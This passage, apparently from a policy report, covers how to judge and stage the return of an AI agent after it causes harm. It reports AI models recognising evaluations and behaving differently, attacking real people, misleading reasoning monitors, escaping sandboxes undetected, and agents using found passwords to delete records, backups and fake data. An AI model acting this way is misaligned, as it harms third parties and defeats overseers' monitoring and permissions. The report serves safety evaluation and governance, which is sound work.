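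Evidence also accumulates slowly in small stages. A service with a million sessions a day could reach 6 million in six days at full release, but would need 600 days at 1 per cent of its traffic. A small first stage therefore limits the harm if the repair has failed, but is much less useful for finding out whether it has.

An incident during the first stage would be far more informative than the absence of one. Even at the old rate, the chance of an incident in 100,000 sessions is only about 5 per cent, so the developer would have to consider that the repair might have made things worse. If a single incident occurs later, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs 9.5 million sessions instead of 6 million to bring the bound down to the old rate.

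The upper bound is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations about what to do can backfire, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. For example, an approver might think it equally likely that a repair worked completely or did nothing. The chance that it did nothing falls only from 50 to 49 per cent after 100,000 clean sessions, and falls below 5 per cent after 6 million.

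The approver's opinion before the first stage therefore matters more than that stage's result. A developer will usually start out more optimistic than a regulator, so the approver should write down its own estimate, with reasons, before the model returns.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that adding up several bounds compounds their pessimism. If none of ten kinds of incident has occurred in *n* sessions, a developer that adds the ten separate bounds of 3/*n* gets 30/*n*, but the bound for all ten together is still 3/*n*.

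### Counting precursor events

Tracking precursor events, which are lesser failures of the same kind as the incident, reduces the number of sessions needed to a manageable level. Suppose the agent produced one precursor per 10,000 sessions, and 200 precursors for every serious incident. About 30,000 sessions without a precursor would then be enough to show that the precursor rate has fallen.

| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the event's rate | Chance of no incident if the repair did nothing | Chance of no precursor if the repair did nothing |
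|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 99.5% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 98.5% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 95% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 61% | Practically zero |
| 6 million | 1 in 2 million | 5% | Practically zero |

A stage can provide useful evidence even if some precursors still occur. If the repair had no effect, 100,000 sessions would produce ten precursors on average, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only about 0.3 per cent. A developer that saw two could therefore be fairly sure that the precursor rate had fallen.

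This shortcut works only if precursors and incidents fall at about the same rate. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes were useful precursors because they quickly showed that its first repair had failed. But an update could teach the cars to avoid lanes closed with cones but not lanes closed by patrol cars. If Waymo counted only entries past cones, its count would then fall to zero while police officers remained in danger.

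Before the return, the developer should choose which precursors to track and check old records to see whether they became more common when incidents did. After a single incident, there may be too little data for that check. Hindsight also makes the check harder, because a near miss looks like a warning once an accident has followed it, even if the same kind of near miss was just as common in months without an accident.

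### Miles and sessions

Researchers met the same problem with driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, estimated that the cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

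The rule of three gives the lower end of that range. In 2013, 32,028 people died on US roads over about 3 trillion miles of driving, according to Fortune (2016), or one death per 94 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than ordinary traffic. After 10 million miles, a fleet exactly as deadly as ordinary traffic would still have a 90 per cent chance of no deaths.

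The same calculation applies to the software update Cruise made after its 2023 crash. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show by driving alone that the update had helped, it would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash, roughly 6 to 60 times the distance its cars had covered without a driver.

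Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot prove safety before a release. A larger fleet can cover the necessary distance sooner, but it puts more people at risk. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving non-stop would need more than 12 years to drive far enough to assess their death rate, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. She also warned that very strict standards might prevent the widespread use that would be the true test of safety.

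A popular AI service collects sessions much faster than a vehicle fleet collects miles, so 6 million sessions is often a realistic target. But it is harder to argue that the next million sessions will resemble the last million.

### Why clean sessions prove less for AI

Attackers change their methods to defeat a model, whereas road conditions don't change to defeat a car. A hundred thousand sessions with ordinary customers may include no serious attempt to get past the safeguards. If someone later publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people could use it the same day, and the earlier clean record would give no upper bound on the harm.

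Developers also keep changing the product. Strictly, a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. A service with a million sessions a day and a new version every month would never reach 60 million sessions on one version. An approver might count some of the earlier evidence toward a small update, but small changes can interact, as OpenAI found when several apparently helpful changes made GPT-4o sycophantic.

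A repair may also cover only the reported case. For example, the block rate of over 99 per cent for Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier applies only to one known technique. The first customers to get a model back are often the ones the developer knows best, and they may give it safer work than later customers will.

### What a 99 per cent block rate means

An attacker who keeps trying is likely to get past a safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 300 attempts, it rises to about 95 per cent.

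Logging and account bans change that calculation by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer bans an account at its first blocked request, an attacker with one account gets a single try and a 1 per cent chance of success. If the ban comes at the fifth blocked request, the chance is about 5 per cent, and the attacker needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. Logs can also help the developer link those accounts, find the request that got through, and close the gap before others use it.

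Real attempts are rarely independent. If a safeguard always produces the same result for the same request, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked one. But attackers learn from each refusal and can reuse any wording that works. A task that takes ten dangerous answers would need about 1,000 independent attempts on average, but an attacker who had found a reliable wording might need only a few more attempts to finish it.

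Bans also affect innocent people. If the safeguard wrongly blocks one harmless request in 100, a programmer who makes 100 ordinary requests has the same 63 per cent chance of being blocked at least once. A developer that automatically bans people after one block would lose many legitimate customers, so it needs a second check before banning anyone.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests can produce evidence faster than ordinary use, but only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said a key issue was that models recognise evaluations and change their behaviour as a result. AISI built a more realistic setting that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

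Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

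A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic tried to measure this by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. It found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

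Without that estimate, a cautious approver could discount the affected tests. If 43 of 100 clean trials were affected, 57 would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 per cent to about 5 per cent.

A model can also behave worse when it believes that nothing is real. In July 2026 Mythos 5 was working on a cybersecurity exercise for AISI, with access to the real internet, when it attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning it called its targets "personas". When a model recognizes a test, the results may therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

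### How much monitors miss

A count of zero incidents is weak evidence if incidents would go unnoticed. For this reason, AISI treats its monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound. If a monitor catches only half of incidents, the developer in the earlier example needs 12 million sessions with no detected incidents instead of 6 million.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

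One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often they leave content out without being told to.

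AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

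Monitors usually work better when they can read a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with this access outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. But the reasoning can mislead a monitor. During one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. When Anthropic later ran several monitors on the record of the incident, one that relied on the model's reasoning missed it because the model had argued persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

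Before treating a month without alerts as evidence of safety, a developer should plant known examples of bad behaviour among ordinary sessions and measure how many its monitor finds. It also makes sense to use monitors that rely on different evidence, so that one misleading argument cannot defeat all of them.

### One correct answer or sixteen

A model can pass a test and then fail the same test, or a slightly different one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions cover 136 problems, each in four versions. The researchers gave 18 models six tries at every question and calculated how often a model would be right on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on four tries at all four versions.

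| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Small differences between models on one try become large when a model has to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when every try must be right.

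The pattern of failures is also useful for planning tests. Astra's score barely drops when it has to answer the same question correctly four times, so it tends to get a given question either always right or always wrong. Most of its failures appear only when the question changes. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family of four question versions, it was usually with only one of them.

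Kelly and colleagues tested accuracy on harmless questions, most of them chosen because some model had already failed them, so their percentages can't predict how often a repaired model will cause harm. But a safeguard can be inconsistent in the same way. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may accept it when the request is repeated or reworded.

### Testing the repair

A replay of the incident is the natural first test because it can often trigger a failure that might take millions of ordinary sessions to appear. In AISI's July exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A model with the same tendency would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 13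 independent runs without such an action.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, show how to make a replay more informative. They took the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its long task and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator responding to its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

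When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. A developer therefore can't test a repair by asking the model what it would do.

A replay needs enough repeated trials to support a conclusion. If a repaired model attacked in none of 25 samples, its true rate of attack could still be as high as 11 per cent. A replay also provides weaker evidence if the model recognises it as a test. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replay, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often.

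Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it recreated the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a substantial improvement, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the models' training, so it can't be sure the improvement will carry over to other situations.

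A repair that passes the replay should next be tested on variants the developer has not seen. Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because none combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 varied scenarios in which a model might attack people unconnected with its task. An approver could commission a similar set after the developer has finished the repair, so the developer cannot train on it. If the approver kept most of the set secret, it could use the set again after updates. Kelly and colleagues did this with their exam, publishing 112 questions and holding back 432.

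Outsiders should also attack the safeguards, because they have no stake in the repair and may try methods its designers did not consider. They should know how the repair works, since real attackers may find out, and test the exact configuration that will return to service. The rule of three does not apply to the result, because skilled attackers choose their attempts rather than sampling them at random. The effort they need to get past the safeguards is a better measure. For instance, an approver could require the repaired model's safeguards to withstand a team of similar skill to AISI's for much longer than the six hours GPT-5.5's lasted.

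## A staged return worked through for an AI agent that caused harm

The following incident is fictional. A company sells an AI agent to about 20,000 organisations, which give it access to their files, databases and internal software. A hospital group asks it to free up storage before a move to a new records system. The agent mistakes thousands of allergy and medication records for duplicates. When the database blocks the deletion, the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it to delete the records and their backups. Doctors work without the records for two days. Six patients receive drugs they are allergic to, and two suffer lasting injuries.

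Similar deletions have happened, though without injured patients. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours, and one that long at a hospital could kill patients. Two days after the deletion, the founder said the company had its data back (Euronews, 2026).

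Suppose, as in the previous section, that the agent caused one serious incident per 2 million sessions and one precursor event per 10,000. A precursor here is any attempt to delete or overwrite data when the task did not require it, or to use a password that nobody gave the agent. An attempt counts even if a control blocks it. Suppose also that the law lets a regulator suspend the agent and set the terms of its return.

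### Published proposals for restoring agents

Many recent papers propose ways to grant an agent more or less autonomy, but fewer deal with returning an agent to use after it has caused harm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and proposes certificates based on these levels. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also defines five levels, based on how much accountability an organisation will accept. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers incidents, but mainly the response to them.

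*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) gives the most complete return procedure, though it is for robots. A suspended robot at first needs a person to confirm each consequential step, then works under full supervision for a set period. It regains its authority after an audit, a root-cause analysis and confirmation of the repair. In the stages below, the analysis and repair come before any customer uses the agent, because a supervisor may not be quick enough to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

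Eide and Holt let a robot's authority shrink automatically but require human review before it grows. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies the same rule to each of an agent's skills separately, so an agent could regain permission to edit spreadsheets long before it could edit databases again. The stages below use both ideas.

*SCOPE-DT* (2026) instead restores authority once a verifier confirms that the agent has met a list of obligations specific to the incident. This could be quicker for a small, well-understood fault. But the list covers only the problems people have recognised, while a staged return also limits the harm from those they have missed. *AIR* (2026) builds containment and recovery into the agent's own working loop. That would make both faster, but an agent that has just used somebody else's password should not decide whether it has recovered.

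Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have no empirical validation, and the thresholds below have none either.

### The five stages

| Stage | Users | Tools and permissions | Minimum exposure | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspension | None | None | None | 737 MAX grounding |
| 2. Repair and offline testing | Developer's staff, outside testers | All tools, in simulated systems with no outside connection | 300 replays of the incident, plus unseen variants | 737 MAX certification tests |
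| 3. Supervised use | 50 volunteer organisations, no hospitals | Copies of data only; a person approves every change | 100,000 sessions over at least four weeks | Uber's test loop in Pittsburgh |
| 4. Wider use with restrictions | Vetted customers, no hospitals | Live data; a person approves irreversible acts; one hour of unattended work | 6 million sessions | TOUCH programme for Tysabri |
| 5. Full service | Everyone, with hospitals last | Normal tools; a person still approves deletion of patient records | 30,000 hospital sessions on copied records before live access | TOUCH's continuing checks |

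The precedents support the kind of step in each row, but the numbers and the combination of all five steps are new proposals. The gates and triggers in the next table are also new, except for the division of approvals, which follows the previous discussion of who should sign.

| Stage | Gate to the next stage | Who signs | Re-suspension trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every running copy stopped; evidence with an outside investigator; later gates published | Investigator, then regulator | Discovery of a copy still running reopens the search |
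| 2 | No destructive act in the replays; controls hold against a deliberately misbehaving agent; staff restore deleted data in a drill | Board committee, outside testers, then regulator | A failed replay restarts the repair |
| 3 | No more than two precursors | The same three | A third precursor, or any change without approval: back to stage 2 |
| 4 | No request for a seriously destructive act, even one that a reviewer refused | The same three, plus the health regulator | More than five precursors in 100,000 sessions: back to stage 3. A completed destructive act: full suspension |
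| 5 | None, but permission expires after a year | Regulator renews it | As in stage 4, plus any patient harmed by the agent's actions |

**Stage 1.** Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. Eide and Holt give the example of a robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. They would have the robot reach a safe position and then hand over to a qualified person. Similarly, the developer here should let the agent complete or reverse its current step, immediately block all deletions, and send each customer a list of unfinished work. The underlying model can keep answering questions without tools, since the fault concerns what the agent does with access to other systems.

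Engineers then save the exact model, its instructions, memory and permissions, and the versions of its tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends recording the whole sequence of actions that led to an incident, including the agent's reasoning and how much autonomy it had. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises isolating and documenting a faulty component before deleting it, so that the repair does not destroy evidence. The developer also searches old logs for other victims, as Biogen did with its trial records.

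The regulator publishes the pass marks before the repair begins. Ideally the developer would have drafted them before selling the agent, since *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends specifying recovery at deployment.

In **Stage 2**, investigators need to find out which limit failed. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, identifies six places where a limit can fail: the instructions, the permissions, the interface, the command that runs, the saved state, and the recovery features. In one incident, an agent failed to move some files and fell back on a command that deleted them.

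In the hospital case, the agent had been told not to touch live records. The permissions failed because they restricted the agent's own account but not the other accounts it could use. Investigators trace its behaviour to training that rewarded finished tasks without penalising the use of unauthorised access. They also find an organisational fault. Eleven customers had reported smaller deletions, and support staff had blamed all of them on user error.

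The developer retrains the agent and also sets limits that the agent cannot override. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, recommends access controls that make a forbidden action impossible over instructions not to take it. Such instructions failed in 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after being explicitly told not to change code, according to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

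With 300 clean replays, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, which is still too high for an agent with administrator access. Testers therefore also instruct a copy of the agent to delete records and check that the controls stop it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, would likewise credit a safeguard only if it works under realistic failure. The incident then becomes a test for every later version, as Eide and Holt propose.

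**Stage 3.** The volunteers give the agent replaceable copies of their data. Its delete function appears to work but moves files to a store the agent cannot reach. Researchers can see what the agent would have deleted, although an agent that recognises the copies may behave better than it would with live data.

Fifty organisations running 100 sessions a day each reach 100,000 sessions in 20 working days. A repair that did nothing would pass this gate about 0.3 per cent of the time, while one that cut precursors tenfold would pass about 92 per cent of the time. Allowing no precursors would be too strict, because the tenfold repair would then fail 63 per cent of the time.

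IMDA reports that Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, used similar limits for an ordinary launch of coding agents. The agency began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools.

**Stage 4.** The agent now works on live data, and at 100,000 sessions a day the minimum exposure takes two months. The restrictions protect customers but make the evidence harder to interpret, because if reviewers refuse every dangerous request, a record without incidents may reflect their decisions more than the agent's behavior. The gate therefore counts the agent's requests for destructive acts as well as the acts it completes.

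The evidence also applies only to the limits in force when it was collected. Srivastava proposes tying each piece of evidence to one configuration and, when something changes, discarding only the evidence that depends on it. Raising the limit on unattended work from one hour to eight would therefore require new evidence about long tasks but not new tests of the backups. The developer should relax one limit at a time so that, if precursors increase, the likely cause is clear.

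The trigger, set at more than five precursors in 100,000 sessions, or one day of use, would detect a return to the old rate about 93 per cent of the time. It would rarely go off by chance if the repair had cut the rate tenfold.

**Stage 5.** If the suspension takes two weeks and the repair three months, vetted customers get the agent back after about four and a half months and hospitals after more than six and a half. Hospitals start with copied records because six million sessions in offices and warehouses don't show how the agent handles a patient's file. The permission expires after a year because, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out, an agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent has not changed. For example, a hospital might connect it to the system that dispenses drugs. A change like that should trigger a review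 before the year ends.

### What the restrictions cost users

| Restriction | Main protection | Cost to users | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to live systems | The agent cannot damage them | Staff must make every change themselves | None in the earlier cases |
| Human approval of irreversible acts | A person can stop a mistake | Delays, and skilled staff on call | TOUCH's call to the prescriber |
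| Time limit on unattended work | Errors have less time to build up | Long jobs stop overnight or need splitting | TOUCH's six-monthly renewal, loosely |
| Vetted customers | Only organisations with tested backups take part | Paperwork; small firms wait longest | Mythos 5's approved organisations |
| No hospitals until last | Patients are not exposed to an unproven repair | Hospitals lose even harmless uses, such as scheduling | Waymo's freeway ban |

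Read-only access protects best against deletion, but it removes most of the reason to buy an agent. The five stages therefore include it only as a fallback, for example for hospitals if nobody finds the root cause. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads, so it also needs limits on where it can send data.

The burden of approvals depends on how many tasks need them. Dayos, a company that automates office software, sorted its own IT requests by risk before it launched an agent. According to IMDA, the agent handles 60 per cent of them without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30 per cent, and may not touch the remaining 10 per cent. If customers' work were similar, the agent could do most tasks without approval. But these were one company's internal requests, including many password resets, and a hospital would have more tasks in the higher-risk tiers.

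The list of acts needing approval should cover payments, messages and changes to other people's bookings as well as deletions, because these can also be irreversible. In August 2026 an AI assistant booking a gym class removed another customer from the waiting list and could not undo it, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency and its partners, says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

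Approval does little good if reviewers click through requests without reading them. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject a request and how long they take. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers aren't paying attention or that the agent is behaving well. The developer could find out by planting harmless fake requests to delete important data and requiring reviewers to catch at least 95 in every 100. Too many requests also tire reviewers, so GovTech let its agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking.

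Vetting should concentrate on backups, because they determine whether deleted data can be recovered. In March 2026, a coding agent deleted both the live systems and the backups of two education businesses, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Customers in stage 4 would have to keep a backup that the agent cannot reach and show that they can restore it.

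### Conditions on the developer

The regulator also has to be able to rely on what the developer tells it, so the developer should publish an account of the incident, including the eleven earlier complaints, within 30 days. Cruise's missing footage is the precedent for requiring the full account at the start.

An outside investigator should read the logs directly, from a copy that neither the developer nor the agent can alter. Hospital logs contain private information, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacting them in incident reports and giving investigators more complete versions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* mentions keeping logs for at least six months. Here, six months would pass before hospitals had the agent back, so the developer should keep the logs until at least a year after full service resumes.

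One named executive at the developer should sign each application to move to the next stage, and face a personal penalty for knowingly leaving out important facts. The hospital group needs a responsible person too, because it left an administrator's password in a file and kept its backups where the agent could reach them. The personal penalty is a new proposal, but holding customers to conditions has a precedent in the FAA's checks on individual airlines.

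The people harmed should not have to wait for compensation until the returned agent makes money. O'Brien and colleagues suggest refunds or service credits, but these would go to the hospital, not to its patients. Before stage 4, the developer should pay to restore the records and fund an independent compensation scheme for the patients. Funding the scheme should be enough to pass the gate. If the developer had to settle every claim first, it might press injured people to accept a quick offer, or one disputed claim might hold up a safe product for years. No regulator in the earlier cases made a return depend on compensation, so this condition is also new.

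### If nobody finds the root cause

If the investigators know how the agent got the password but not why it used it, the precursor counts lose much of their value, because nobody can tell which lesser failures share the incident's cause. An approver then has to rely on counts of serious incidents, which take millions of sessions to be informative, and on controls that work whatever the agent tries to do.

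The agent could still return, but only as far as stage 4, with its delete function permanently off and hospitals limited to a read-only version. The FAA's return of the Boeing 787 to service is a precedent for going ahead without a full explanation, provided the repair contains the danger. If outside testers can also get past the controls, decommissioning would be the right choice, because neither the cause nor the consequences would be under control. O'Brien and colleagues recommend considering it when fixes are not robust enough. The developer should have a year to find the cause before the regulator decides between permanent limits and retirement.

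### If a successor is ready first

If a developer finishes a new model while the old one is still in stage 3, the new model should start at stage 2 with the replay, because it may have learned the same habit from similar training. Under Srivastava's approach, evidence about unchanged backups and access controls would carry over, but evidence about the old model's behaviour would not. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, similarly lowers an agent's autonomy if a model upgrade pushes its results past a threshold. The conditions on disclosure and compensation still apply to the company, whichever model it sells.

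Fast development also makes it more likely that a useless repair will pass by chance. If a developer submits 20 useless repairs to stage 3, the chance that at least one passes is about 5 per cent. This report therefore makes a new proposal, that the developer should register every candidate before testing it and the regulator should demand more sessions after each failure.

### If a rival's agent has the same fault

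The developer should tell its competitors how the failure happened before it publishes details that could help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues recommend borrowing this practice from cybersecurity, where affected companies get time to repair a flaw before the public learns of it.

In one of their scenarios, a developer also campaigns to keep other large models off the internet until a suitable test exists. The limit would cover any model trained with more than 70 per cent of the computing power used to train the faulty one. This limit would restrict some safe models and miss smaller dangerous ones. After the hospital incident, the replay already provides a test, so the regulator can run it on every comparable agent. FAA directives are a partial precedent, but extending one to other manufacturers' products is new.

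Agents that fail should move to stage 4 restrictions immediately, even if they have harmed nobody. They should be suspended completely if they have caused serious harm, or if the restrictions don't stop them in tests. Hospitals could then lose several agents in the same week, so the regulator should leave read-only versions running where it can and give hospitals time to arrange staff cover.

The common fault may lie outside the models. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data combined Anthropic's model with Cursor, a coding tool from another company. Testers should repeat the replay, changing one component at a time. If different models fail with the same tool but not without it, the tool's maker has to repair it, and every agent that uses the tool needs the restrictions until then.
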